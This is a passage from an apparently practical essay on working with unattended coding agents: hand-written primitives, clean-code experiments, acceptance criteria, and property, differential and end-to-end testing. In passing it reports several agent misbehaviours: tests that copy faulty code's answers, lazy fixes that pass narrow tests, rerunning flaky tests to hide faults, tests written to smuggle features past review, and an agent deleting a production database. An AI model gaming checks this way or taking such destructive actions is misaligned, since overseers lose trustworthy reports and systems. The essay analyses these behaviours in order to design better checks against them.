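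The kit's documentation shows that the templates leave the agent little to decide. Adding a service, according to *Providers*, requires a settings file, a provider file that extends BaseProvider, a folder with one action per file, and a few lines that register the result. Shared code can handle the web requests. An example in *Actions* posts a chat message in about ten lines. It takes a channel and a text, sends them to one address and returns the reply. The kit already handles login headers, timeouts and the decoding of replies, so the agent mainly has to get the address and the fields right. The kit's front page, *Integrations SDK*, lists 204 actions across the ten services.

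By the standards set out for placeBox, the kit does well at keeping each primitive to one job but less well at avoiding hidden state. By default, it loads passwords and settings from the computer's environment, so the same code can work on one machine and fail on another. A caller can instead pass the settings explicitly, which would be safer for an unattended run. The chat example also specifies only that it returns a dictionary, without listing the fields.

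Agrawal's post has no date, but it seems most likely to be from the second half of 2025, so the models involved were much weaker than today's. It links to a June 2025 essay by the company Cognition against building multi-agent systems, and it describes the best models of the day as bad at working with sub-agents.

It is also one developer's account without a control. Agrawal doesn't report how many bugs each version had, and the hour doesn't include the time spent on the design and the templates. Agrawal had also seen two versions go wrong before the third attempt, so starting again from a bare prompt might have gone better too.

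The job was also easy for an agent to check, because online services respond in text and an agent with an account can read whether its message arrived. Agrawal's experience therefore suggests that primitives reduce mess and inconsistency, but it offers little evidence on whether they help when the result appears on a screen. The one example from interface work is v0, a tool that generates web pages. Agrawal thinks it became more useful than its rivals because it relied on shadcn/ui, a library of ready-made buttons, menus and forms.

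Thoughtworks' *The primitive paradox* uses "primitive" in a second sense, to mean the basic operations an agent can carry out while it works, which earlier sections called tools. Its advice is similar. Thoughtworks recommends giving agents small, well-described operations rather than older interfaces designed for people, and warns of an agent that meets a "storage full" error and deletes the production database to make room. The two meanings can overlap in one piece of code. One line in Agrawal's kit turns an action, which a programmer would call from a program, into a tool that an agent can call directly.

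### Languages, names and files

*Agentic Coding Recommendations* (Ronacher, June 2025) gives advice about the code around the primitives, drawn from working mostly with Claude Code and its cheaper Sonnet model. It recommends the programming language Go for new server software because Go passes information explicitly, its tests are simple to run, and it rarely changes in ways that make old examples wrong. Python caused more trouble because some of its popular tools supply values to a function implicitly, and agents kept getting those wrong.

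This is another example of the hidden-state problem, which Ronacher's other advice also addresses. Ronacher recommended using functions with long, descriptive names instead of classes, and putting permission checks in the file where the agent was working, because it would overlook them elsewhere. Tools had to respond quickly and report misuse clearly. For example, Ronacher's command for starting the development server gave an error if the server was already running, since agents would otherwise start a second copy. In one session, an agent got this error and looked in the log for the running server's address.

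Ronacher expected the post to age badly, and parts of it probably have. Avoiding screenshots to save tokens made more sense when models were more expensive and worse at interpreting images. A preference for Go based on the mistakes of mid-2025 models also needs retesting. The advice to make dependencies visible should last longer, because an agent still has to find a dependency before it can account for it.

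*Clean Code for AI Agents* (Akita, April 2026) ranks the rules in Robert C. Martin's *Clean Code*, a 2008 book about writing programs that other people can understand, by how much they help an agent. Small functions and files come first, since agents often read files in pieces. Akita suggests functions of 4 to 20 lines and files under 500 lines. Distinctive names also rank high, because agents navigate code by searching for text. A search for "data" or "handler" returns dozens of irrelevant matches, while a search for `placeBox` finds the function and the places that call it.

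Akita considered duplication worse for agents than for people, since an agent may update one copy and miss the others. He ranked formatting near the bottom because an automatic formatter can settle it. He departed most from the book on comments. Martin regarded most of them as a sign of unclear code, but Akita wants to keep those that explain why the code is the way it is, such as a comment about the bug that made an odd-looking line necessary. In Akita's experience, agents don't follow most of these rules unless someone writes them down. The suggested list of rules uses about 500 tokens each time the model reads it.

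Agrawal and Ronacher disagree about inheritance, where new code takes over behaviour from a parent class such as BaseProvider. Agrawal's kit depends on it, while Ronacher advises against it. Ronacher would also rather have the agent write more code than add another outside library, but Agrawal's favourite example of a good primitive is a library. Both are describing what worked for them. When an agent can't see its output, a widely used library has an advantage over new code because thousands of people have already looked at it.

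### Experiments on clean and messy code

Researchers have started to test whether agents do better in well-organised code, a broader question that partly covers whether primitives help.

Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, used 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions. They scored each with CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 that drops when code has problems such as deep nesting or overcomplicated functions. Half the programs were healthy, with scores of at least 9. Models had to tidy up each program without changing its behaviour, and the programs' tests showed whether they had succeeded. (Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, which are more expensive, got only 1,000 programs.)

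| Model or agent | Tests still passed, healthy code | Tests still passed, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| GLM-4 | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The five smaller models broke healthy programs clearly less often. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, although with a fifth of the programs the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Claude Code also made cautious changes, often just renaming variables and fixing the layout.

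One weakness of this design is that the healthy and unhealthy programs were different programs, so some may have been harder to work on for reasons unrelated to tidiness. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) addressed this by comparing clean and messy versions of the same six projects, three of them private so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. In three projects, agents made clean code messy by merging small functions into larger ones, duplicating logic and adding dead code. In the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Tests confirmed that both versions of each project behaved the same way.

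Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs. The task descriptions didn't name any files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Hidden tests checked the result from outside. The agent passed 91.3% of these tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, which is no real difference.

This complicates the case for primitives, because merging helper functions into the code that calls them comes close to removing primitives. In the three projects where this was done, the cleaner version's pass rate was between 3.3 points lower and 1.5 points higher. But an agent that already passes over 90% of the tests has little room to improve, and these were tasks with text results that the agent could test itself. An agent that can test its work may recover from messy code by spending more effort, but it can't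 do that when the fault appears only on a screen it can't see.

On the cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. On tasks that involved several parts of a project, it used 10.7% fewer input tokens and went back about half as often. The token saving was unreliable, appearing in only 16 of the 27 tasks meant to show a difference.

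Two of the tasks show what kind of tidying helps. In a library for reading Java programs, the cleanup had replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens. The files were no smaller, but the agent could search for the helper it needed. In a job-scheduling program, the cleanup had added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. These results are good evidence for Akita's advice about names. They also suggest that a primitive should replace complicated code, because one that surrounds it gives the agent more to read.

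The evidence supports Akita less on comments. One project's cleaner version had about 8,200 more comment lines than its messier twin and used 1.2% more input tokens. After Trivedi and Schmitt removed redundant comments and evened out the rest, it used 18% fewer. Part of the change came from shorter files. Akita also advises against comments that state the obvious, but keeping every comment an agent writes can use more tokens, and Trivedi and Schmitt did not measure whether useful comments prevent mistakes.

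Tidy code also seems to take fewer tokens to review. For *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents review and fix 465 pull requests written by other agents. Each additional CodeHealth point went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. At that rate, going from a typical unhealthy score of 2.8 to a typical healthy score of 9.7 would save about 22% to 35%. The effect disappeared when Gullstrand Heander and colleagues adjusted for file size, so long files may be most of the problem.

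Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in clean code. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose product measured cleanliness in their experiment. Trivedi and Schmitt's finding of no difference in pass rates is more believable because it goes against their employer's interest.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent writes the building blocks. They started with 1,377 programming tasks from existing benchmarks. They emptied out functions that each task would involve, keeping the names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite the contents. They kept only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. An agent then did each task twice, once on top of the human code and once on top of the rewritten code.

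Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent succeeded less often on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It did better in three and tied in one. Patel and colleagues then looked at tasks where only one version succeeded. The odds that this was the human version were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92) when the agent had changed how a function checked its inputs or handled errors. In a typical case, the human function raised an error and the agent's returned an empty value. The length and complexity of the rewritten functions didn't predict which version succeeded.

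For placeBox, that would mean an agent rewriting the function to return the top left corner when nothing fits. The name, inputs and ordinary results would stay the same, and a test that only tried legends that fit would pass. This is a good reason to specify errors in the written interface and test them.

The finding has limits. A model labelled the failures, and it traced only about a fifth of those it examined to one of these changes. The human code may also have had an unfair advantage, because the tests for the follow-up task came from projects whose developers were building on that code. The drop appeared after only two steps, so how it develops over a long run is still unknown.

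None of these experiments compared agents with and without hand-written primitives on tasks whose output the agents couldn't see. A fairly simple experiment could do this by supplying tested layout functions in half the runs of a set of interface or game tasks and comparing the rendered results. The closest existing work is *The Observability Gap*, where the agent built its own function library and failed because of one bad collision function. For now, the case for primitives in visual work rests on Agrawal's report, some indirect experiments and the reasoning above. I expect the benefit to be real but smaller than enthusiasts suggest.

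### Cheap rewrites and early abstractions

Some developers will wonder why they should build the primitives first, now that agents can rewrite bad code so easily. In July, Willison praised Jarred Sumner's account of using agents to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig programming language to Rust. These developers might argue that if an agent can rewrite an entire program, it can surely tidy up some legend code whenever it becomes a nuisance.

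That attitude is reasonable for prototypes and other throwaway code. But somebody has to notice that the code is bad before an agent can rewrite it, and an unattended agent has no reason to change a legend when it has detected no problem. Sumner also had a working program to compare the new one with, whereas a new chart has no older version, so a rewrite could replace one unseen mistake with another.

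Rewritten code also needs maintenance. In November, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, on several attempts by others to convert it to Rust with agents. The agents took about three weeks to turn 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In that time, the original project merged just over 200 bug fixes, and none of the rewrites had them. Someone working alone can avoid this by stopping other changes during a rewrite, but a team usually can't.

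Agents also don't reliably improve the structure of code when they tidy it. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined agents' changes to open-source Java projects and found that small, cosmetic edits made up a slightly larger share of agents' changes than of people's. In the code-review experiment, the fixing agent addressed all the review comments, but the median CodeHealth score did not change. A developer who wants a rewrite to produce better building blocks should therefore specify which ones.

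A more serious worry is that a primitive written too early may be wrong, and an agent will build fifty calls on top of it. For instance, placeBox assumes that everything is a rectangle, which would make it awkward to use on a page full of pie charts. A person would soon get annoyed and change the function, but an unattended agent may just keep adding workarounds. Even a correct abstraction can be wasteful, as in the scheduling program, where extra helpers made the agent use more tokens.

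Agrawal's own project suggests how to avoid this. The two templates came after two messy versions, when it was clear what every service had in common. The kit also has an action called raw_request, which sends any request to a service when no existing action fits, so the agent doesn't have to bend the templates to handle an unusual case. For the chart, the equivalent would be a function that accepts exact coordinates. It would have a distinctive name, so that a person could find every use of it in the morning and look at those boxes first.

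Primitives can also be built too late. Ronacher found that an agent could build a web interface without shared components for a while, but once its styling was scattered over 50 files, it was very hard to get the agent to redesign anything without breaking something else. The best time to build a primitive is probably after the second or third similar piece of code, but in an overnight run it is probably before the agent starts, because nobody will be there to notice the repetition.

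### Choosing what to write by hand

An agent can draft placeBox and it still counts as written "by hand", as long as a person decides its inputs, its outputs and what counts as an error, then reads the code and looks at the result. A sensible procedure for a job like the chart follows.

1. Build one small example of the finished thing while watching, such as a chart with one legend and one pop-up label. Note every correction that depended on looking at the screen.

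2. Write down the decisions behind those corrections: where a box goes, how wide a label may be before the text wraps, which colours remain readable on a dark background. Leave out anything the compiler or an ordinary test would catch, because the agent can fix those mistakes itself.

3. Cross off whatever the browser, the game engine or a well-known library already handles. Page layout may deal with the legend, and a charting library may deal with the labels.

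4. Estimate what each remaining decision would cost if the agent had to make it every time. If a decision comes up u times, goes wrong with probability p and takes f hours to find and repair, the expected cost is u × p × f. With twelve floating boxes, a 5% risk for each and two hours per repair, that is 1.2 hours, so a function that takes an hour to write and test is just about worth it. With three boxes it is 18 minutes, and a person might as well check them in the morning. These numbers will be guesses, but they do stop people from writing a primitive for something that happens once.

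5. Write the primitives that are left, starting with the most expensive decision. Give each one a written interface, including its errors, and test the errors as well as the ordinary results. Then look at the output on a real screen at every size that matters.

6. Let the agent use each primitive once while someone watches. If it passes the wrong thing, improve the name or the error message before blaming the model. If it needs something the primitive can't do, the abstraction is probably wrong, and this is the cheapest time to find out.

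The agent also has to know that the primitives exist. In *The AI cost of JavaScript frameworks*, agents working with Next.js opened its AGENTS.md file in two of five runs and its separate file of agent instructions in one. They never used the documentation server that came with Nuxt, another framework. A developer should therefore name placeBox in the task itself or in instructions that the harness always loads, because the agent may never open a separate manual.

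Even then, an agent may stop calling the function halfway through the night and start choosing coordinates again. A simple safeguard is to keep all the code that positions boxes in one file and have the build fail if code anywhere else sets a position. The agent then gets a text error within seconds, before anything else depends on the mistake.

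## Defining done and writing checks the agent can run

A build that fails when stray code sets a position enforces one decision. The agent also needs a definition of when the whole job is finished, which "add a legend to the chart" doesn't provide. A specification states in writing what the finished software must do, precisely enough to check the result against it. Anyone who leaves an agent running overnight has to write the specification beforehand, because the agent can't ask them what "fits on the page" means while they're asleep.

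### From a wish to acceptance criteria

In *Closing the Loop*, Lhotka (2026), an open-source developer, gives "make the login page better" as an example of a bad request and calls it a wish. The agent will certainly change something, but neither the agent nor the developer can tell whether the change was right. The alternative is a definition of "done" that both can read, such as a failing test, a planning conversation saved as a file in the project, or a list of acceptance criteria (the conditions the software must meet before anyone accepts it).

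As well as behaviour, the list should cover speed, memory use, download size and running cost where they matter. Lhotka wants them in the specification as targets because the agent is likely to ignore them otherwise. A change that passes every test but makes the program slower counts as a failed attempt.

Regehr (2026) makes this argument more generally in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*. Coding agents sometimes do excellent work on tightly constrained jobs, but nobody can trust them to do a part well if they are free to do it badly. Regehr proposes removing these freedoms one by one with automatic checks.

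For the chart, the wish might turn into this:

| The wish | Acceptance criterion | How the agent can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The legend fits | At every page width from 320 to 1280 pixels, it lies inside the page | Measure it in a browser |
| It doesn't cover the data | Its rectangle doesn't meet any rectangle the data occupies | Measure both |
| People can read it | It has one entry per line, in the line's colour, in text of at least 12 pixels | Read the entries and their styles |
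| Nothing else breaks | Tapping a line still opens its label, and the old tests pass unedited | Run the tests |
| The page stays fast | The chart appears at most 50 milliseconds later than before, taking the median of 20 loads | Time the old and new pages on the same machine |
| It costs nothing to run | The page downloads at most 5 kilobytes more and uses no paid service | Compare file sizes and list outside requests |

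The limits are only examples. The speed limit compares two versions because a fixed limit could fail if the computer was busy. Regehr also advises telling the agent which requirements are hard, which are soft, and what to do when they conflict. Here, a legend that takes 60 milliseconds might be acceptable, but one that covers the data never is.

The developer doesn't have to type all this. Lhotka describes the job in a few sentences, has the agent draft the specification and then corrects it. The draft often includes edge cases that Lhotka wouldn't have bothered to write down. For a chart legend, these might be a chart with no lines or one with twenty.

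Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured what missing requirements cost. They built 100 tasks from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where each client had paid at least $4,000. The agent started from an incomplete request and delivered a program, which counted only if it passed all its hidden acceptance tests. Two models did every task under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions to a simulated client first | Complete requirements from the start |
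|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably makes vague requests look worse than they are. The hidden tests had to start each program in a particular way and feed it particular inputs, and an agent that couldn't ask about these details may have had to guess them. The comparison between the other two columns is more useful. Agents that could ask unlimited questions, and were told to ask about those details, still did 26 and 32 points worse than with the full requirements. A developer who knows the requirements should therefore write them down and use the agent's questions to find gaps. Even with the full requirements, more than a quarter of the jobs failed. Li and colleagues also left out design work that was hard to judge objectively, the kind of work most like the chart.

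Constraints are the worst thing to leave out of a request. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents succeeded about 34 percentage points less often when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous. *AM-Bench* estimates that answering the agents' questions would have closed almost none of that gap, whereas for missing goals it would have closed the whole gap of 12.5 points. Agents probably don't ask about a constraint when nothing hints that it exists. A constraint such as "don't cover the data" therefore belongs in the request even if nobody has time to define it properly.

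For repairs, the error itself seems to be the most valuable thing to include. *Asking What Matters* (2026) compared types of information across 700 underspecified programming tasks and found that error details were more strongly associated with success than implementation details, environment set-up or the abstract goal. A misplaced legend produces no error message, so a check has to create one.

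### Compilers, type checkers and unit tests

It makes sense to run checks in order from fastest to slowest. A misspelt function name can make every later test fail, and the compiler finds it in seconds.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What a good failure message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Broken grammar, unknown names, text where a number belongs | A valid number that is wrong | The file, line and column |
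| Unit test | A wrong answer to an example someone wrote down | Examples nobody thought of | The input, the expected answer and the actual one |
| Property test | Inputs nobody thought of that break a stated rule | Whatever the rule leaves out | The rule and a simple input that breaks it |
| Differential test | Any difference from a trusted program | Faults the two programs share | The input and both outputs |
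| End-to-end test | Parts that work separately but not together | Anything a user does that the script doesn't | The step that failed and the state of the program |

A type checker reads code without running it and looks for values of the wrong kind. It would reject the text "390px" where placeBox needs the number 390. But 300 and 242 are both numbers, so it can't distinguish a legend that runs off the page from one that fits. Even checks that take little compute can use many tokens if the agent keeps failing them, because each new attempt uses more. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found that agents repeatedly write code that doesn't compile when the language is unfamiliar.

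A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. The three placeBox calls in the previous section would make good unit tests, because a person chose the answers. When an agent writes both the code and the test, it can make the same mistake in both, as with the legend tests that took their expected position from the faulty code. *The Specification Spectrum* also warns that if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, such as an empty list, the unit tests pass and the program is still broken.

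Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 runs in which six models repaired real projects. The agents' test files had substantially more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a condition is false. Printing a value may help the agent at the time, but it won't make a test fail if another edit changes that value two hours later. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files and still solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. A run that adds 200 tests may therefore be no better than one that adds ten, and a reviewer should look at what the tests assert.

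### A property test for the legend

A property test checks a rule against many generated inputs, looking for one that breaks it. Its two main parts are a generator, which produces the inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each result is acceptable. More generally, an oracle is a trusted source of correct answers for a check. When an input fails, the testing library usually tries simpler ones until it finds the simplest that still fails, a process called shrinking.

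For the chart, the rule is that the legend's rectangle lies inside the page and doesn't meet the data's rectangle. With fast-check, a property-testing library for JavaScript, it might look like this:

```js
// measure(width) opens the page at that width and returns the rectangles
// the browser has calculated, in pixels.
async function legendRule(width) {
  const { page, legend, data } = await measure(width);

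  const off = Math.max(page.left - legend.left, legend.right - page.right,
                       page.top - legend.top, legend.bottom - page.bottom);
  if (off > 0)
    throw new Error(`At ${width} px the legend runs ${off} px off the page.`);

  const across = Math.min(legend.right, data.right) - Math.max(legend.left, data.left);
  const down = Math.min(legend.bottom, data.bottom) - Math.max(legend.top, data.top);
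  if (across > 0 && down > 0)
    throw new Error(`At ${width} px the legend covers ${across} × ${down} px of the data.`);
}

await legendRule(390);
await legendRule(1280);
await fc.assert(fc.asyncProperty(fc.integer({ min: 320, max: 1280 }), legendRule));
```

Suppose the agent places a 120-pixel-wide legend 300 pixels from the left edge of a 390-pixel-wide page. The legend ends at 420 pixels, so the test reports that it runs 30 pixels off the page.

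A lazy fix would start the legend at 262 pixels, so that it ends at 382. That fits on a 390-pixel screen, so a test of only the phone and desktop widths would pass. A test using the generated widths would fail, because the legend still runs 22 pixels off the page on a 360-pixel phone.

If a share q of the possible inputs breaks the rule, N random inputs find at least one of them with probability

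P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The lazy repair fails at 62 of the 961 widths, or 6.5%. If the library draws widths evenly, a hundred inputs, the usual default, would expose that fault 99.9% of the time, but a fault at a single width only about 10% of the time. The agent could test all 961 widths before it finishes, which would take about a minute and a half at a tenth of a second each. Testing every combination becomes impractical once the generator also varies the labels, the fonts and the number of lines. If the generator never draws a width below 400, q is zero for the lazy repair and no number of inputs will expose the fault.

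A legend with no text and no width also passes the rule, because it never covers anything. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a sorting function that loses items still passes a test that its output is in order. The usual remedy is to add a second rule that such results would fail. The sorting function must keep every item, and the legend must have one readable entry per line. Regehr found this worked well when Codex wrote part of a compiler's analysis. One tool checked that the analysis's claims about a program were true and another checked that they were precise, so Codex couldn't succeed with claims that were true but useless.

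The rule is also slightly too strict unless the overlap test uses several smaller data rectangles, as placeBox does.

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, lists four kinds of rule that suit almost any project:

- **Round trip:** saving a chart and loading it again gives the same chart.
- **Invariant:** something always holds, as in the legend rule.
- **Idempotency:** doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, such as tidying the labels.
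- **Equivalence:** a fast version gives the same answers as a slow, simple one.

Osmani values these tests because the library picks the inputs, so they don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. The agent may still write the rule, but *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that this is less risky than having it write expected answers, because a rule usually needs simpler logic than the code it checks. The legend rule, for example, doesn't need the logic for placing a legend.

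Naziri and colleagues have the best evidence that agents can write useful property tests. They had an agent write them for ten large programs, including compilers and databases, and sent maintainers 180 bug reports. The maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three, and most of the rest are pending. Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the other 156 cases, the program kept running and returned a wrong result. For example, a text-replacement function in the ArangoDB database returned nothing when it should have returned an empty string. A badly placed legend is the same kind of fault, since the program still runs without an error.

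The low rejection rate somewhat overstates the agent's accuracy, because another agent discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read every report before sending it. More encouragingly, 78% of the tests were based on rules stated in documentation, so a developer who writes a good specification is also giving the agent rules it can turn into tests.

The study's main warning is that tests suffer when a program shows little of what it does. Cronie, which runs jobs at set times on Linux, reads a file in which each line is either a setting or a job, but it doesn't report how it read each line. One of the agent's tests worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum, followed by the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as a setting. The test is clever, but most developers would rather add a command that prints how cronie read the line. For the chart,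 `measure` serves this purpose, and without it the agent would have no rectangles to test.

### Comparing with a program that already works

A differential test gives two systems the same inputs and compares their outputs. If one system is trustworthy, it serves as the oracle, so nobody has to write expected answers. Osmani recommends these tests for large migrations, with random inputs or a sample of real traffic. The test should ignore irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and needs a list of approved changes. For the chart, the old page can at least show what should happen when a reader taps a line.

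*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February, describes a project that depended on such an oracle. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. At first the agents worked through test suites with hundreds of independent tests, so each could fix a different failure. But compiling the kernel was one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one.

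Carlini solved this by bringing in GCC, an established C compiler. A new script compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the files from the agents' compiler were fine. If it didn't, at least one of them was faulty, and the script could recompile some of them with GCC and try again. In the simplest version of this search, each build halves the number of files that could be at fault, so ten builds can find one bad file among 1,024. Each agent could now track down a different bug.

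Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled two particular files in the same kernel. Halving the set of files fails to isolate these faults, because both halves work once the pair is split. Carlini also had to search for pairs of files that failed together but worked separately.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that can build Linux for three processor families and pass 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because an agent will solve whatever problem its tests define, even if it is the wrong one.

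Much of that effort went into the tests' output. The tests printed a few lines at most and wrote everything else to log files, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. Agents would also spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

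The compiler needed GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, its own assembler and linker were still buggy, and new features often broke old ones. It also passed its tests while containing errors that other tests would have found easily. John Regehr, whose research group makes two generators of random C programs, Csmith and YARPGen, saw the compiler silently mistranslate 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen in an early trial. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator turned up no more mistranslations.

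Those generators were already well known. In 2011, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that Csmith had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Regehr believes the agents' compiler wouldn't have had its bugs if the generators had been in the testing loop from the start. GCC was an excellent oracle for the kernel, but an oracle can help find bugs only on the inputs that are tested.

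Carlini had also asked for an optimising compiler, one that produces fast programs. The agents wrote plausible optimisation code, but the compiled programs ran slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Regehr speculates that the agents would have done much better with a simple count of executed instructions and GCC's figure as a target.

### End-to-end tests, and tests that fail at random

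For the chart, an end-to-end test might open the page at 390 pixels wide, as a reader would, wait for the lines, tap one and confirm that its label appears. If a team could have only one kind of test, Osmani would choose end-to-end tests, because they are hard to pass unless the feature works. A unit test may replace the rest of the program with stand-ins, and the agent can carry the same misunderstanding into both the stand-ins and the feature.

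Osmani compares two failure messages from a shop. The unit test's message says only that something timed out after 30 seconds. The end-to-end test's shows that registration and the shopping cart worked but the order button stayed disabled, because the payment form never loaded. The comparison is a little unfair, since a careless end-to-end test can time out just as unhelpfully. It does show what to write. Each step should have a name, and a failure should report the last step that worked and what the page contained at that point. (The next section deals with screenshots.)

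"Hard to fool" also needs qualifying. After 543 end-to-end tests had passed, Meiklejohn's festival pages went live with cards that did nothing when tapped. An end-to-end test shows that one route through the program works, and presumably none of the 543 tapped those cards and checked that something happened. Osmani suggests keeping a feature map that lists what users can do, how they do it and what should happen. This would at least make such a gap visible.

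These tests are also slower and more likely to fail at random, as Osmani's *Agentic Verification* (2026) concedes, so the advice is to keep a small number of valuable ones. Lhotka avoids part of the problem by building a command that runs the same code as the screen. An agent can use the command faster and more reliably than buttons. But testing through the command can't catch a button that isn't connected to anything, so a few tests still have to use the real page.

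Random test failures do more harm than they seem to. If each of 50 tests fails randomly 2% of the time, 64% of runs will have at least one false alarm. A person learns which tests to ignore, but according to Osmani, an agent learns to rerun them instead of fixing the code. Rerunning hides real faults, because a label that fails to open half the time will pass at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. An unreliable test is better left out of the overnight run until someone has repaired it.

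When tests take ten minutes, an agent will make several changes before each run, and then it can't easily tell which one broke the page. Osmani would save the slow tests for just before the agent commits its changes. The compiler, the unit tests and checks at a few dozen generated widths can run after every edit.

### Centaur and the case for generated tests

Dan Luu, a programmer who spent the first decade of his career at the chip designer Centaur, would put the effort elsewhere. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Centaur tested its processors. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were running tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines generated new tests, and the rest reran tests that had once found a bug. A full pass through those old tests took three months, so designers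 ran a ten-minute selection before committing a change. One or two engineers sorted the failures and rejected false alarms.

Centaur wrote almost no tests by hand and no unit tests. Nobody reviewed code by default, though a designer could ask for a second opinion on something tricky. Luu says the company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. He argues that running a thousand different tests in a day is more likely to find a bug than running the same test a thousand times, which is roughly what most software companies do.

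Luu thinks this suits coding agents because they write more code than anyone can review. But he has a low opinion of the tests they write, and people he talks to who care about quality rate them between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer, told him that agents write tests that are just "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The tests rarely cover a user doing something perverse, or several unusual conditions occurring together. In Luu's experience, the people who praise agents' tests had done very little testing before.

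His view of fuzzing is more mixed. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures, and Luu uses the term to include property tests. As of June, a fuzzer written by an agent would find real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes. But when he looked at what these fuzzers covered, he found that they missed basic things a person would include even in a hurry. The agents didn't think about which inputs were likely to cause failures, and when Luu told them, they combined the inputs badly. They did well only with a lot of direction.

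He still prefers even a mediocre fuzzer to asking a model to find bugs. On average, fuzzing found a bug sooner, found more bugs and raised fewer false alarms, although the model's answers vary so much between attempts that asking sometimes works better. A fuzzer also reports each failure with an input that anyone can run again, whereas a bug reported by a model may be plausible but not real.

Naziri and colleagues' results partly support Luu. On the compilers and the PostgreSQL database, the agent's tests covered 73% to 85% as much code as the leading specialist fuzzer. On the compilers, they found four crashes and the best fuzzer found 23, with none in common. The comparison favours the fuzzers, because they tested whole programs while the agent's tests concentrated on 30 features of each. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and would have missed most of the wrong results that the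 agent's rules exposed. So the agent was worse at inventing inputs than at stating what should be true of the outputs, which fits Luu's complaint fairly well.

Luu and the Claude Code team disagree less than it first appears. Both distrust unit tests, and Osmani's second recommendation is property tests. Osmani worries most that the parts of a feature don't work together, while Luu worries most that nobody has tried the input that breaks it. Neither offers measurements comparing the two approaches. Osmani writes for the company that sells Claude Code, and Luu is generalising from a company that employed one test engineer per designer and, by his estimate, put about 55% of its effort into testing. Luu says his method has since worked on every kind of software that people told him it wouldn't suit.

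Published manuals define what each processor instruction must do, so Centaur's machines could run new programs all night and detect wrong results. For a page, the hard part is finding an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the result is right. If someone can state a rule, as with the legend, Luu's approach is the better use of an unattended night, because the computer can try thousands of pages that no one would have scripted. Without such a rule, a handful of scripted visits is about the best that automatic testing offers.

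The two approaches also combine easily. The chart's end-to-end script can take its page width, labels and number of lines from a generator, tap a random line and check the legend rule after every step. When the script finds a failure, the agent should save the exact input that caused it as a permanent test, as Centaur did, so that the same bug can't return unnoticed overnight.

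## Showing the agent what appears on the screen

The checks in the previous section find only the faults that somebody described in advance. A picture of the screen can reveal others, such as a line chart with no lines. In the experiments with VF-Coder and AgentDrawBench, agents made modest gains when they could see their output. How much a picture helps depends partly on how the agent captures it and what other evidence comes with it.

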